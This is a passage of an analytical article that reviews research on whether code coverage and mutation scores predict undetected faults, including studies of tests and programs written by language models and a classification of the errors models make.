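Language models have also reduced the effort mutation testing takes, which weakens the oldest objection to it. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) describes a tool that takes an engineer's plain-language description of a fault, such as a message reaching the wrong audience, and generates both mutants of that kind and tests that kill them. Atlassian's *Rovo Dev CLI and mutation testing to write better tests* describes giving a coding agent the goal of killing mutants in the code of Jira, the company's project-tracking software. In *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits says it wants tools to waste less time on redundant mutants. If no test fails when a line is removed, there is little point in trying every other change to that line, which fits Google's finding about mutants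 on the same line.

Most of this advice is about finding weak tests, and the studies of human code support it well. Thoughtworks goes further, describing the goal as making a passing suite "a reliable signal of functional correctness", but it cites no measurements for that. In the studies of real faults, suites with higher mutation scores tend to detect more of the mistakes human developers made, at least when the tests' expected results are right. Applying these findings to AI-written code assumes that a model's mistakes are coupled to mutants about as often as a developer's.

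*Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives a reason to expect coupling in human code: faults probably arise as a developer turns an idea into code, when any word or symbol may come out wrong. A model might make similar slips, or it might correctly implement the wrong idea, and only experiments can show how often it does each. The proportions matter because some kinds of fault are much easier to uncover with mutants than others. Titcheu Chekam's dissertation also covers 3,902 faulty programs from an online programming contest, and how well mutants uncovered the faults in them varied significantly across 40 classes of fault.

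Suppose a test suite catches 90% of the wrong programs whose faults are coupled to mutants and 30% of the others. If 73% of the wrong programs have coupled faults, as in the Java study, the suite catches 74% of all wrong programs (d = 0.74). If 30% of programs are wrong before testing (p = 0.3), a program that passes then has a 10% chance of being wrong. If only 40% of a model's wrong programs have coupled faults, d falls to 0.54 and the chance rises to 16%, even if the mutation score is the same.

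## The case that the scores say little about real defects

Sceptics argue that test suites with higher scores find more faults simply because they have more tests. A larger suite runs more of the program, kills more mutants and exposes more faults, so coverage, mutation score and the number of faults found would rise together even if the first two had no effect of their own. Suite size is then a confounder, a factor that affects both the scores and the number of faults found. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the correlation it explains.

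### How suite size can produce a correlation

Suppose a program has 20 faults and a researcher tries eight test suites on it, two for each row of the table.

| Tests in the suite | Coverage | Faults found by the two suites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 3 and 5 |
| 10 | 50% | 3 and 5 |
| 100 | 80% | 11 and 13 |
| 100 | 90% | 11 and 13 |

Across all eight suites, the Pearson correlation between coverage and faults found is 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. But among suites of the same size, those that cover 90% of the code find no more faults than those that cover 80%. Mutation scores could follow the same pattern.

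Coverage can rise without the tests detecting more defects because, as with the delivery tests, it doesn't measure how well the tests check results. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a test that adds 6 to a running total and checks that the total is even. The test covers every line and branch, but it would still pass if the code that does the adding were removed, because the total would stay at 0, which is also even.

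Groce and colleagues say supporters of coverage need to show that it correlates at least moderately with fault detection across realistic programs, suites and faults. They also need to show that the correlation isn't due to something as trivial as suite size, since in that case it would be easier to count the tests.

### Coverage when suite size is fixed

The best-known test of this idea is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). It reviews twelve earlier studies, eight of which found some link between coverage and fault detection beyond the effect of test suite size. But until shortly before this work, nobody had used a program of more than about 5,900 lines.

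Inozemtseva and Holmes took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and made 31,000 test suites from random subsets of the developers' own tests. For each program they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test suites, Kendall's correlation between statement coverage and mutation score was between 0.81 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, it fell in every program, though by very different amounts. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. They concluded that low coverage can reveal code that needs more tests, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective.

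Stricter kinds of coverage did no better. The strictest one in the study requires tests for every combination of conditions in a decision and resembles a measure that US aviation rules mandate for the most critical aircraft software. It ranked the test suites in almost the same order as statement coverage did.

The experiment measured effectiveness by mutants killed rather than real faults found, which probably made coverage look better. A test can't kill a mutant on a line it never runs, so some correlation between coverage and mutation score is inevitable. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also calculated the share of mutants each suite killed among those it reached. On this measure, the correlations with coverage were generally low among suites of the same size. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation was negative even before they controlled for size, because the suites with higher coverage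 ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it.

Jain and colleagues compared files in 45 Java projects and found that coverage explained 57% of the variation in mutation score, but only 2% when they left out the lines that no test ran. Groce and colleagues add that mutation tools spread mutants evenly through a program, while real faults may cluster. Coverage could therefore be less closely linked to real faults than to mutants.

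### Mutation score when suite size is fixed

Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that mutation score might be a good substitute for coverage. Four years later, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, tested mutation score in a similar way, but on real faults. They used 231 faults from the Java collection that Just and colleagues had studied without holding suite size constant, and 68 from the four sets of Unix tools. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew thousands of random suites from the pool.

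When test suites varied in size, most of the correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When size was fixed, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 in both Java and C. Papadakis and colleagues concluded that most of the association was an effect of size. A statistical model that used both size and mutation score predicted detection better than either did alone, so size did not explain all of the association. But even that model's predictions were mostly only moderately good.

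Part of the reason may be that so few mutants behave much like the real fault, fewer than 1% in a study by Papadakis and colleagues. Killing those mutants barely raises the score, and chance differences in how many others a suite kills can easily hide the increase.

A high score was still useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites had a statistically significant advantage in detecting 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the advantage averaged 11% in Java and 46% in C. For the other 40% of the Java faults, there was no significant advantage. A team can't know in advance which kind of fault its code contains, so it can't tell how much protection a high score provides.

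### The objection to fixing suite size

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argued that these experiments were designed to answer the wrong question. Holmes, who had co-written the 2014 study, was among them. Developers write tests to exercise a feature, reproduce a bug or raise coverage, rather than to reach a certain number, and the suite grows as a result. If aiming for coverage leads a developer to write more tests, and those tests find more faults, then holding the number of tests constant removes part of the benefit of aiming for coverage. The same correlations would appear whether larger suites raised coverage or aiming for coverage produced larger suites.

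The number of tests is also a poor measure of a test suite's size. One test may run a few instructions and another millions, and a developer can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check.

Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in the study of real faults. A suite either detects a fault or misses it, while mutation scores vary continuously, so the correlation between detection and score cannot reach 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

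For example, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool expose one fault in the Closure compiler. A random suite with a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of them, which limits the correlation to 0.56. Chen and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.31, which is more than half that limit and so less weak than it looks. For 15% of the Java faults, the limit at this suite size was below 0.1, so even the strongest possible relationship would have looked negligible.

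Fixing the size of the test suites can also strengthen a correlation. For a fault that only one test in the pool exposes, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 among suites of mixed sizes, but 0.57 to 0.70 among suites of the same size. If size were creating the correlation, fixing size should have weakened it for this fault too.

The limit does not apply to the 2014 experiment, because a suite's mutation score, unlike the detection of a single fault, is not a yes-or-no result. The drop to almost zero for Joda Time therefore needs another explanation. It might come from confounding, or from developers' habit of adding tests to raise coverage, in which case coverage would work partly by making suites larger.

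For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues built suites by picking the developers' tests at random and keeping only those that raised coverage, or only those that killed another mutant. They then compared each suite with a random one of the same size. Suites built either way detected the 231 Java faults more often than the random suites did. Selecting tests by mutants had no advantage over selecting them by coverage until the suite covered everything the available tests could reach. After that, the best approach was to switch to selecting tests that killed more mutants.

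This is good evidence that a test which adds coverage or kills a mutant is worth more than one chosen at random, but predicting how many errors remain is a different problem. Coverage can help predict that number without causing detection, as long as the two keep rising together. In the example with 20 faults, a suite with 90% coverage finds about 12, or 60%, so a researcher could expect a similar result from another suite built the same way with the same coverage. The prediction would fail for a suite of 10 tests that a developer reworked to reach 90% coverage. If only the number of tests matters, that suite still finds about 4 faults.

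Suite size may matter less when language models write the tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found little evidence that suite size strongly confounded the correlation between these scores and the suites' effectiveness.

### Coverage and defects reported after release

All these experiments use faults or mutants that researchers already know about. Counting the defects that users report after release is the nearest thing to a direct measure of the errors that testing missed, but the count leaves out defects that nobody notices or reports.

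Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong (2009) studied Microsoft's Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system from Avaya. After adjusting for the number of changes made before release, they found that users of both products reported fewer problems where coverage was higher. Testing effort grew exponentially with coverage, so each further reduction in problems took more effort than the last.

The adjustment affected the results. *Code coverage and postrelease defects* (Kochhar, Lo and colleagues, 2017) reports a small correlation between higher coverage and fewer defects in the unadjusted figures for the Avaya product, but at Microsoft higher coverage went with more defects.

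Developers may test the riskiest code most, so better-tested files can have more defects left even when testing removes more of their defects. Suppose a complicated file starts with 10 defects and a simple one with 2. Developers cover 80% of the complicated file, and testing removes half of its defects. They cover 40% of the simple file, and testing removes a quarter. The complicated file now has 5 defects left and the simple one has 1.5. The starting number of defects matters here just as p does in the formula for residual error.

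Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects of 5,000 to about 238,000 lines. For each project, they took a release at least six months old, ran its tests and counted the bugs reported against it. Coverage ranged from 0.1% to 93% and averaged 38%. Across the projects, they found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs, whether or not they adjusted for the size and complexity of the code.

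Kochhar and colleagues also traced bugs to individual files by finding the changes that fixed them. Files that were larger, more complex or changed more often tended to have higher branch coverage. Files with more changes also tended to have more bugs, so the risky files were somewhat better tested. The researchers therefore held constant each file's complexity, its number of changes and the number of other classes it used. With these held constant, each extra percentage point of branch coverage was associated with 0.3% fewer bugs.

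At that rate, a file with 90% coverage would have about 11% fewer bugs than a similar file with 50%. If coverage were the share of errors that tests catch, it would have 80% fewer, because a tenth of its errors would remain, compared with half in the other file.

Kochhar and colleagues reported that the correlation between coverage and bugs was also practically zero at the file level. Their bug counts suggest a somewhat larger effect. The last column of the table shows the number of bugs in each group divided by the group's lines of code.

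| Coverage of the file | Files | Bugs | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 20,212 | 588 | 0.27 |
| 30% to 60% | 2,734 | 84 | 0.22 |
| 60% to 80% | 3,644 | 78 | 0.16 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 91 | 0.14 |

The rate of bugs in the best-covered files is about half the rate in the least covered. The correlation is still near zero because at least 97% of the files had no traced bug, and when bugs are that rare, even halving their rate barely affects the correlation. However, the table does not adjust for differences between projects. A project with few users may receive few bug reports regardless of the quality of its code.

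Other field studies also found fewer bugs in code that tests run. *Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) examined SAP HANA, a large commercial database system, over 72 periods. In 70 of them, the covered code had fewer bugs than if bugs had been spread evenly. Kochhar and colleagues also describe a study by Ahmed and colleagues of many systems from GitHub and Apache, in which statement coverage and mutation score each correlated at most weakly with fewer bug fixes. But parts of a program that at least one test ran had half as many fixes as parts that no test ran. The clearest difference in the field is therefore between code with some tests and code with none, which doesn't help distinguish a suite that scores 70% from one that scores 90%.

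Adjusting for risk cannot remove every source of bias. Mockus and colleagues found that developers' experience, the type of functionality and the use of remote teams were related to both coverage and quality. Coverage still had an effect after they accounted for these factors. But a good team may also review its code more carefully, which would make coverage look more useful than it is.

These field studies all date from before language models wrote much production code. The releases in the study of 100 projects came out in 2013 or earlier. To repeat such a study on AI-written code, researchers would need a record of which code a model wrote. They would also need to adjust for different factors, since a developer's experience is a poor predictor of the risk of defects in that code.

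## The case that model-written code breaks the link

Most of the evidence so far, for and against the scores, comes from human mistakes. Some researchers doubt that it applies to language models. They argue that coverage and mutation testing suit the slips of human developers, such as a wrong comparison at a boundary, whereas a model's errors often come from a vague task description or a misunderstanding of the task. Hamidi and colleagues published the main study behind this view in September 2026, an experiment in which models wrote both the programs and the tests. They concluded that coverage and mutation score only weakly predict whether model-written tests find the faults in model-written programs.

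### How the study collected its faults

The tasks came from four sets of Python problems that researchers use to compare models. HumanEval+ has 164 short problems, MBPP has 974 for beginners, BigCodeBench has 1,140 that use many software libraries, and NaturalCodeBench is a much smaller set meant to resemble real requests. Each problem comes with a description, some tests and a reference solution. The five models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. For each task, each model wrote ten programs from the original description and ten from a version with a deliberate defect, such as an ambiguity or a missing detail, for a total of 233,300 programs.

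A program counted as faulty if its output differed from the reference solution's on at least one test. The benchmarks' own tests miss some errors, so a model wrote more tests to expose differences. Of all the programs, 73,785, or 32%, were faulty. That is close to the p of 0.3 in the earlier examples, but half of the programs were written from defective descriptions, so p may well be lower in ordinary use.

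Most of the faults were easy to trigger. About 16% of the faulty programs gave a wrong output on more than 99% of the tests, and the median faulty program gave one on about a third. Five tests picked at random would trigger that median fault 87% of the time. Hamidi and colleagues wanted faults that could plausibly escape testing, so they discarded the 43,272 programs that gave a wrong output on more than a quarter of the tests. From the remaining 30,513, they kept only the program that gave a wrong output on the fewest tests for each model and task. This left 6,066 programs, about 8% of all the faulty ones. Nearly two thirds of them came from BigCodeBench.

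### Suites with the highest possible score

The tests came from LLM-Plain, a simple tool that asks a model to write tests for a given piece of code. It produced about 60,600 tests, roughly ten for each faulty program. For each program and each of the three measures, Hamidi and colleagues drew tests at random from the program's pool. They kept a test only if it raised the score, and stopped when the suite scored as high as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times, because drawing the tests in a different order gives a different suite.

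If the pool were the four delivery tests, a suite chosen for line coverage would always have two tests, one for each return line. A suite chosen for mutation score would need at least three, one for each mutant that isn't redundant.

The table gives the average share of faults that the suites triggered and detected. Each cell gives the results for suites chosen for statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score, in that order.

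| Benchmark | Faults | Triggered | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 520 | 15%, 18%, 17% | 0.8%, 1.1%, 1.4% |
| MBPP | 1,530 | 34%, 50%, 27% | 0.7%, 1.0%, 0.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 3,925 | 40%, 44%, 47% | 1.1%, 1.1%, 1.9% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 91 | 42%, 44%, 39% | 3.1%, 4.9%, 3.1% |
| Average | 6,066 | 32.9%, 38.9%, 32.2% | 1.4%, 2.0%, 1.8% |

The results varied even more between models. On BigCodeBench, the suites triggered 77% to 81% of GPT-5-mini's faults but only 21% to 27% of Llama's. They detected at most 3% of any model's faults there. The highest detection rate overall was 11%, for branch coverage on Llama's 19 faults from NaturalCodeBench.

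### What choosing hard faults does to the figures

The figures describe the hardest 8% of the faulty programs, so they understate how many faults the same tests would trigger overall. If the tests triggered all 43,272 of the easier faults and 39% of the others, they would trigger 75% of the total. If their oracles were also correct and p were 0.3, a program that passed would have a 10% chance of being wrong. Using 39% as d would put that chance at 21%.

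That calculation depends on the oracles. The study's measure of difficulty compares a program's output with the reference solution's, so it shows how easily a suitable input can trigger a fault. A developer has no reference solution to compare with. Hamidi and colleagues measured detection only on the hard faults, but even an easy fault can escape if the tests' expected values repeat what the program does.

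Some of the "faults" may also be reasonable readings of a bad description. Suppose the shop's description of its delivery charges had left out the clause about negative totals. A program that charged 5 for an order of −10 would follow the description but differ from a reference solution that reports an error, so it would count as faulty. A tester who knew only the description could not have detected this "fault". Even the original descriptions have such problems. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), which covers three of the same benchmarks, traces some of the difficulties in 114 tasks to the design of the benchmarks.

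### Which measure did best

According to the abstract, mutation testing was marginally better than coverage at both triggering and detecting faults. But on average, branch coverage triggered 38.9% of the faults and detected 2.0%, compared with 32.2% and 1.8% for mutation score.

Almost all of branch coverage's lead in triggering comes from MBPP. Without that benchmark, the averages are 35% for branch coverage, 34% for mutation score and 33% for statement coverage. These averages weight every combination of model and benchmark equally, so the 91 faults from NaturalCodeBench count as much as the 3,925 from BigCodeBench. If each fault counts equally instead, still without MBPP, mutation score is highest at 43%, followed by branch coverage at 41% and statement coverage at 38%.

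The branch figure for MBPP may be wrong. Hamidi and colleagues also give what appear to be the results for the complete pools of tests, and the MBPP pools triggered 38% of the faults. The branch suites reportedly triggered 50%, but a suite drawn from a pool cannot trigger a fault that the pool misses. In the other results, every suite has a lower triggering rate than its pool, as expected. The paper's text also gives the range of triggering rates as 25% to 78%, while the rates in its table range from 6% to 81%.

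The researchers calculated an effect size wherever two measures differed significantly. It is the chance that a result for one measure beats a result for the other, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means no difference. The effect sizes ranged from 0.35 to 0.58, and most were close to 0.5. The lowest was for Llama on MBPP, where test suites based on branch coverage triggered 40% of the faults and those based on mutation score triggered 15%. Mutation score did better than branch coverage for four of the five models on BigCodeBench, and worse for all five on MBPP. On HumanEval+ and NaturalCodeBench, only one of the 30 comparisons was statistically significant.

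Hamidi and colleagues also compared the three measures with choosing tests at random, counting the faults each approach had triggered after a given number of tests. They concluded that the measures were little better than chance for choosing which tests a developer should check first. On MBPP, statement and branch coverage overtook mutation score only after about 70% of the tests, so a developer would have to check most of the tests before the choice of measure made a visible difference.

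The small size of the programs may explain part of this. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, which uses the same five models and three of the same benchmarks, the tests in most set-ups ran more than 95% of the lines on average. When almost any suite runs nearly every line, line coverage can barely distinguish a good suite from a poor one. Coverage could vary more between suites on a large program with many untested parts, so a weak result on short functions doesn't show that coverage would be equally weak there.

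### Whether the study shows that mutants are not coupled to model errors

Hamidi and colleagues say that the suites missed many faults. They also suggest that mutants, although coupled to human faults, are not coupled to those of language models, and that models therefore make a different kind of mistake. They inferred this lack of coupling from the low triggering rates rather than measuring it, and low rates can have other causes.

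One cause is that the pool lacks a test that would expose the fault. Suppose a model writes > instead of ≥ in the delivery function, and the pool has only the orders of 60 and 10. The mutant that changes > back to ≥ survives because no test uses an order of exactly 50. A suite that matches the pool's score leaves this mutant alive and misses the fault. The fault is still coupled to the mutant, since a non-member's order of 50 would kill the mutant and trigger the fault. The suites in the study had to match their pools' scores, not kill every mutant, so some of the faults they missed could be of this kind.

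The study also lacks a comparison with human faults. Hamidi and colleagues chose faults that few tests trigger, and human faults chosen in the same way would have low triggering rates too. The earlier experiment on Unix tools found that suites with the highest mutation scores exposed about two thirds of human faults, but its researchers made sure every pool had at least five tests exposing each fault. The difference between that result and the 32% here would mostly reflect how each study chose its faults and tests.

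Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured coupling directly in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*. They made mutants of the corrected versions of 851 Java programs with known bugs, then checked which mutants failed the tests that exposed each bug. At least one mutant did so for 67% of the bugs with Major and 40% with PIT, two tools that use fixed mutation operators, and for 91% with the best mutants written by a language model. The researchers also measured similarity by comparing all the tests that fail on the bug with all those that fail on the mutant, so that a mutant that fails nearly every test doesn't look like a good match.

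A similar comparison on model-written programs would test the claim about coupling. Because the tools differ greatly, the result would depend on which mutants the researchers used. Hamidi and colleagues do not name the tool that generated their mutants.

### Faults triggered but not detected

The gap between triggering faults and detecting them is much larger than any difference between the three measures. On average, the suites detected only about one in twenty of the faults they triggered. Even the complete pools detected 3% to 8% of the faults, depending on the benchmark, so choosing tests from them differently could not have helped much.

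The tool that wrote the tests probably accounts for a good part of this. Hamidi and colleagues used LLM-Plain with its default settings. As Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) describe it in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, LLM-Plain gives a model the code, runs the tests the model writes, and returns any errors to the model for correction, up to five times. If a test fails because the program is wrong, the model may change the expected value to the wrong output. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, point out that a tool which accepts only tests that pass on the code it receives cannot reveal a fault in that code. Detection was not quite zero in the study by Hamidi and colleagues, so some failing tests must have stayed in their pools.

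*On the risk of coding before testing* describes a version of LLM-Plain that repairs only compilation errors and leaves failing assertions unchanged. Tests written after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the task description alone detected 25%. These faults were somewhat easier to detect, because the researchers removed only those that more than half of the benchmark's tests exposed. The change in the repair step therefore can't fully explain the higher rates, but those rates make it hard to treat 1–2% as typical of model-written tests.

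Hamidi and colleagues tried to improve the oracles too. They took the tests that had triggered a fault, removed the expected values, and asked a model to write new ones from the task description without showing it the faulty program. If a new test crashed, the model had up to five attempts to repair it. For suites chosen by mutation score, average detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5%. The best result was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1% to 29%. Even so, the new oracles missed about three quarters of the faults that the mutation suites had triggered.

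Detection by the statement and branch suites did not improve. The researchers attribute this to the new assertions leaving the inputs unchanged, which explains why coverage stayed the same but not why detection did. The mutation suites also kept their inputs, and the branch suites had triggered more faults on average, so better expected values should have helped the branch suites at least as much. The results would make sense if the researchers had replaced the oracles only in the mutation suites, or had carried over the old detection rates for the other two, but nothing in the paper confirms either. The rise in detection by the mutation suites is good evidence that hiding the faulty code leads to better oracles, but not that suites with high mutation scores gain more from better oracles than suites with high coverage.

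Mutation score could not have revealed the weak oracles, because the study counts kills without considering them. Requiring a test to fail on the mutant is also a problem here because, as Zhao and colleagues note, mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the original code, which excludes any test that exposes a fault in that code. They therefore did not calculate mutation scores for tests of faulty code.

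A second experiment, by an overlapping team, found a smaller gap. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) took 156 programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder, each with a fault that a random selection of tests had missed. They asked another model, GPT-4.1-nano, to add tests, giving it either the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked or the task description with the untested requirements marked.

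| What guided the new tests | Benchmark | Triggered | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines not yet run | HumanEval+ | 61% | 18% |
| Lines not yet run | LiveCodeBench | 51% | 24% |
| Requirements not yet tested | HumanEval+ | 92% | 49% |
| Requirements not yet tested | LiveCodeBench | 76% | 57% |

Tests guided by code coverage detected 30% of the faults they triggered on HumanEval+ and 46% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. Tests guided by the requirements detected 53% and 75% of those they triggered. In the paper's example of this difference, the faulty program, like the delivery function, has no code for one case in its description. A test of that case adds nothing to line coverage but exposes the fault.

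The tests thus detected from about one in twenty to three in four of the faults they triggered, depending on what the model saw when it wrote them and what happened to tests that failed.

### Equal scores, different numbers of faults

Every suite in the study by Hamidi and colleagues had the highest score that its pool allowed, so they did not compare low-scoring suites with high-scoring ones. The study therefore can't show whether, or how steeply, the chance of a remaining error falls as the score rises, although they describe the scores as weak predictors in their conclusion. Their only evidence that the scores fail to rank suites comes from the weak results against random choice.

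The design does allow suites to be compared with the pools they came from, which had the same scores by construction. On BigCodeBench, the pools triggered 62% of the faults and the mutation suites 47%. The figures were 32% and 17% on HumanEval+, and 53% and 39% on NaturalCodeBench. The extra tests in the pools triggered more faults without raising the mutation score. Faulty oracles can't explain the difference, because triggering a fault doesn't depend on a test's expected values.

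This is the study's best evidence against using a score as d. If p were 0.3 and the oracles were perfect, then based on the BigCodeBench figures, a program that passed its whole pool would have a 14% chance of being wrong, and one that passed only a mutation suite would have a 19% chance, even though the two sets of tests had the same mutation score.

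## Whether language models' errors resemble mutants

A mutation score can stand in for d, the share of wrong programs that the tests catch, only if tests that kill mutants also catch the mistakes models make. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, give an example in which they don't. The task was to join a series of positive whole numbers into one number, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 123. Slightly simplified, a model wrote this:

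```
def join(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result * 10 + n
    return result
```

The function works only if every number after the first has a single digit. For 1 and 23 it returns 33 instead of 123. The classical mutation operators replace arithmetic signs, comparisons and logical connectives, alter constants and delete statements. Here they can change the 10 to 11, the plus to a minus or the initial 0 to 1, or delete the line inside the loop. The task description includes a test that 1, 2, 3 gives 123, and that test alone kills all of these mutants, so the function gets a perfect mutation score despite its error.

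### Which errors models make

In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) classified 333 faulty Python functions written by three early models, Codex, PanGu-Coder and CodeGen. The tasks came from real open-source projects. They found ten patterns of error and gave a function several labels if it had several problems. Misinterpretations of the task made up 21% of the labels and missing corner cases 15%. Invented functions or objects, incomplete programs and "silly mistakes" made up nearly 10% each.

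The mix of errors varied by model. Syntax errors made up 9% of the labels for CodeGen but 3% for Codex, the strongest of the three models. Missing corner cases rose from 6% of the labels for CodeGen to 24% for Codex.

Dou and colleagues classified 5,072 bugs in code written by seven models released between December 2023 and April 2024. GPT-4 failed just under half of a set of programming contest problems. Fewer than 3% of those failures were syntax errors, while 65% were misunderstandings or faulty logic. Missing checks for corner cases accounted for 30% to 54% of the misunderstandings and logic errors on two sets of shorter tasks and on 140 functions from new GitHub projects. On the contest problems, most errors of this kind came from misunderstanding the whole problem or failing to turn it into working logic. The GitHub functions also produced many errors that were rare on the benchmarks,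 such as arrays with the wrong number of dimensions.

Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and saw the same shift across OpenAI's GPT series. As the models improved, low-level errors declined and errors of logic and meaning stood out more. Gao and colleagues advise caution because researchers had studied some models far more than others and so found more kinds of error in them.

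All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and the newest GPT model in the survey is GPT-4o. More recent evidence covers the kinds of error but not how common they are. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines five groups of realistic errors, based on people's mistakes and on models' failures in large code repositories. The groups cover broken contracts between functions, faulty boundaries and conditions, wrong data types or precision, information that wrongly carries over between calls, and departures from the exact behaviour that tests require. Many of these errors appear only on unusual inputs or after several consecutive calls.

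The two classifications by Tambon, Dou and their colleagues cover code that had failed its tests, but residual errors are in code that passes. A syntax error or a call to an invented function usually stops a program as soon as a test reaches it. We can roughly imitate the effect of testing by removing five of the ten patterns that Tambon and colleagues found: syntax errors, invented objects, wrong attributes, wrong input types and incomplete programs. Misinterpretations then rise from 21% to 34% of the labels, and missing corner cases from 15% to 25%. For Codex alone, missing corner cases make up 36% of the remaining labels.

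These two patterns, misreading the task and forgetting corner cases, are also the ones that look most like human errors. Tambon and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who thought a competent developer might well make these two mistakes but would rarely make most of the others. The mistakes most peculiar to models are therefore largely ones that tests catch easily. This is a reason to doubt Hamidi and colleagues' suggestion that mutants are not coupled to models' faults because models make a different kind of mistake than people do. Mutation testing may miss misreadings and omissions in models' code, but it also misses them in human code.

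### Which errors have a matching mutant

The table compares seven types of error with the classical mutation operators. "Faulty code" is the program a developer has to test, and "correct code" is what that program should have been.

| Error | Example | Nearest classical mutant | Would killing mutants expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread requirement | Joins numbers by arithmetic and fails on 23 | None | Only by luck |
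| Missing corner case | Divides by the length of a list that may be empty | Statement deletion, but only in the correct code | Sometimes, if another mutant requires the same input |
| Invented or wrong interface | Calls a function that doesn't exist | None | Any test that runs the line exposes an invented function; a wrong but working call may escape |
| Incomplete solution | Stops partway through the task | Statement deletion, but only in the correct code | Ordinary tests usually expose it first |
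| Wrong algorithm | Takes the best next step when the task needs a search of all routes | None | Only by luck |
| Unrequested addition | Sorts a list that should keep its order | Deletion of the extra step | Yes, if the expected result comes from the task |
| Slip | Starts a running maximum at 0 when all values may be negative | Changed constant | Often, if the tool makes the right change |

Slips are closest to the errors the inventors of mutation testing had in mind, but whether mutants help expose them still depends on the tool. In the table's last example, also reported by Dou and colleagues, a function should return the list with the highest sum. Because its running maximum starts at 0, it returns nothing when no list has a positive sum. Suppose the lists contain whole numbers. A mutant that starts the maximum at −1 differs from the original only when the highest sum is exactly 0, so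 any test that kills it also triggers the fault. A mutant that starts at 1 differs only when the highest sum is exactly 1, where the original returns the correct list. A tool that changes 0 to 1 but never to −1 would not generate the useful mutant.

Unrequested additions are the easiest case. When asked to list a program's command-line flags, Codex sorted them first, although the task didn't mention sorting. A mutation tool that can replace a call with its argument will remove the sorting, and the resulting mutant is the repaired program. A test that kills this mutant uses an input on which the faulty and repaired programs give different outputs, so the tester only needs to check the task to see which output is right.

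Surviving mutants can reveal some mistakes that the mutation score doesn't reflect. CodeGen once wrote an "if" with the same statement in both branches. Negating the condition changes nothing, so this mutant is equivalent to the original code. A developer who looked at it would notice that the condition serves no purpose, but the mutation score excludes equivalent mutants.

### Why missing code is the hard case

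A mutation operator changes existing code, but the delivery function's missing check for negative totals has no line, comparison or constant to change. A tool could insert new checks, but its choice of which ones the program needs would be a guess. The function might lack a check for negative totals, for totals in the wrong currency or for expired memberships, and which of these omissions is a fault depends only on the shop's rule.

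In one real example, Codex wrote a function to check whether a name refers to the computer it runs on. The function compares the name with "localhost" and two standard addresses but omits the computer's own network name, which the reference solution also accepts. A mutation tool can alter each of the three values, and three tests, one per value, kill all of those mutants. None of the mutants gives a tester a reason to try the computer's own network name.

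A test written to kill a mutant sometimes happens to cover the missing case, as with the absolute-value mutant of the delivery function. This happens because changing the existing comparison can change the result for negative numbers. The computer's own name has no such connection to the three strings in the code.

Statement deletion makes omissions look much easier to find than they are in experiments that mutate the corrected program, as Just and colleagues did when they found that 73% of human faults were coupled to mutants. If a function lacks a check for negative totals and a programmer adds it, statement deletion can remove it again, producing a mutant that behaves exactly like the original faulty function. The experiment would count this fault as perfectly coupled, but a developer with only the faulty function has no check to delete and so can't generate that mutant.

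How much this matters in practice is uncertain. In the study of high-priority bugs at Google, about 70% of the bugs had a mutant that could have warned the developers, even though the mutants were made from the faulty code. But the tool mutated the lines that each fix affected, and professional developers had written the code. The figure could be lower for model-written code if omissions make up a larger share of the errors left after the code passes its tests.

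### Faults that look alike and faults that behave alike

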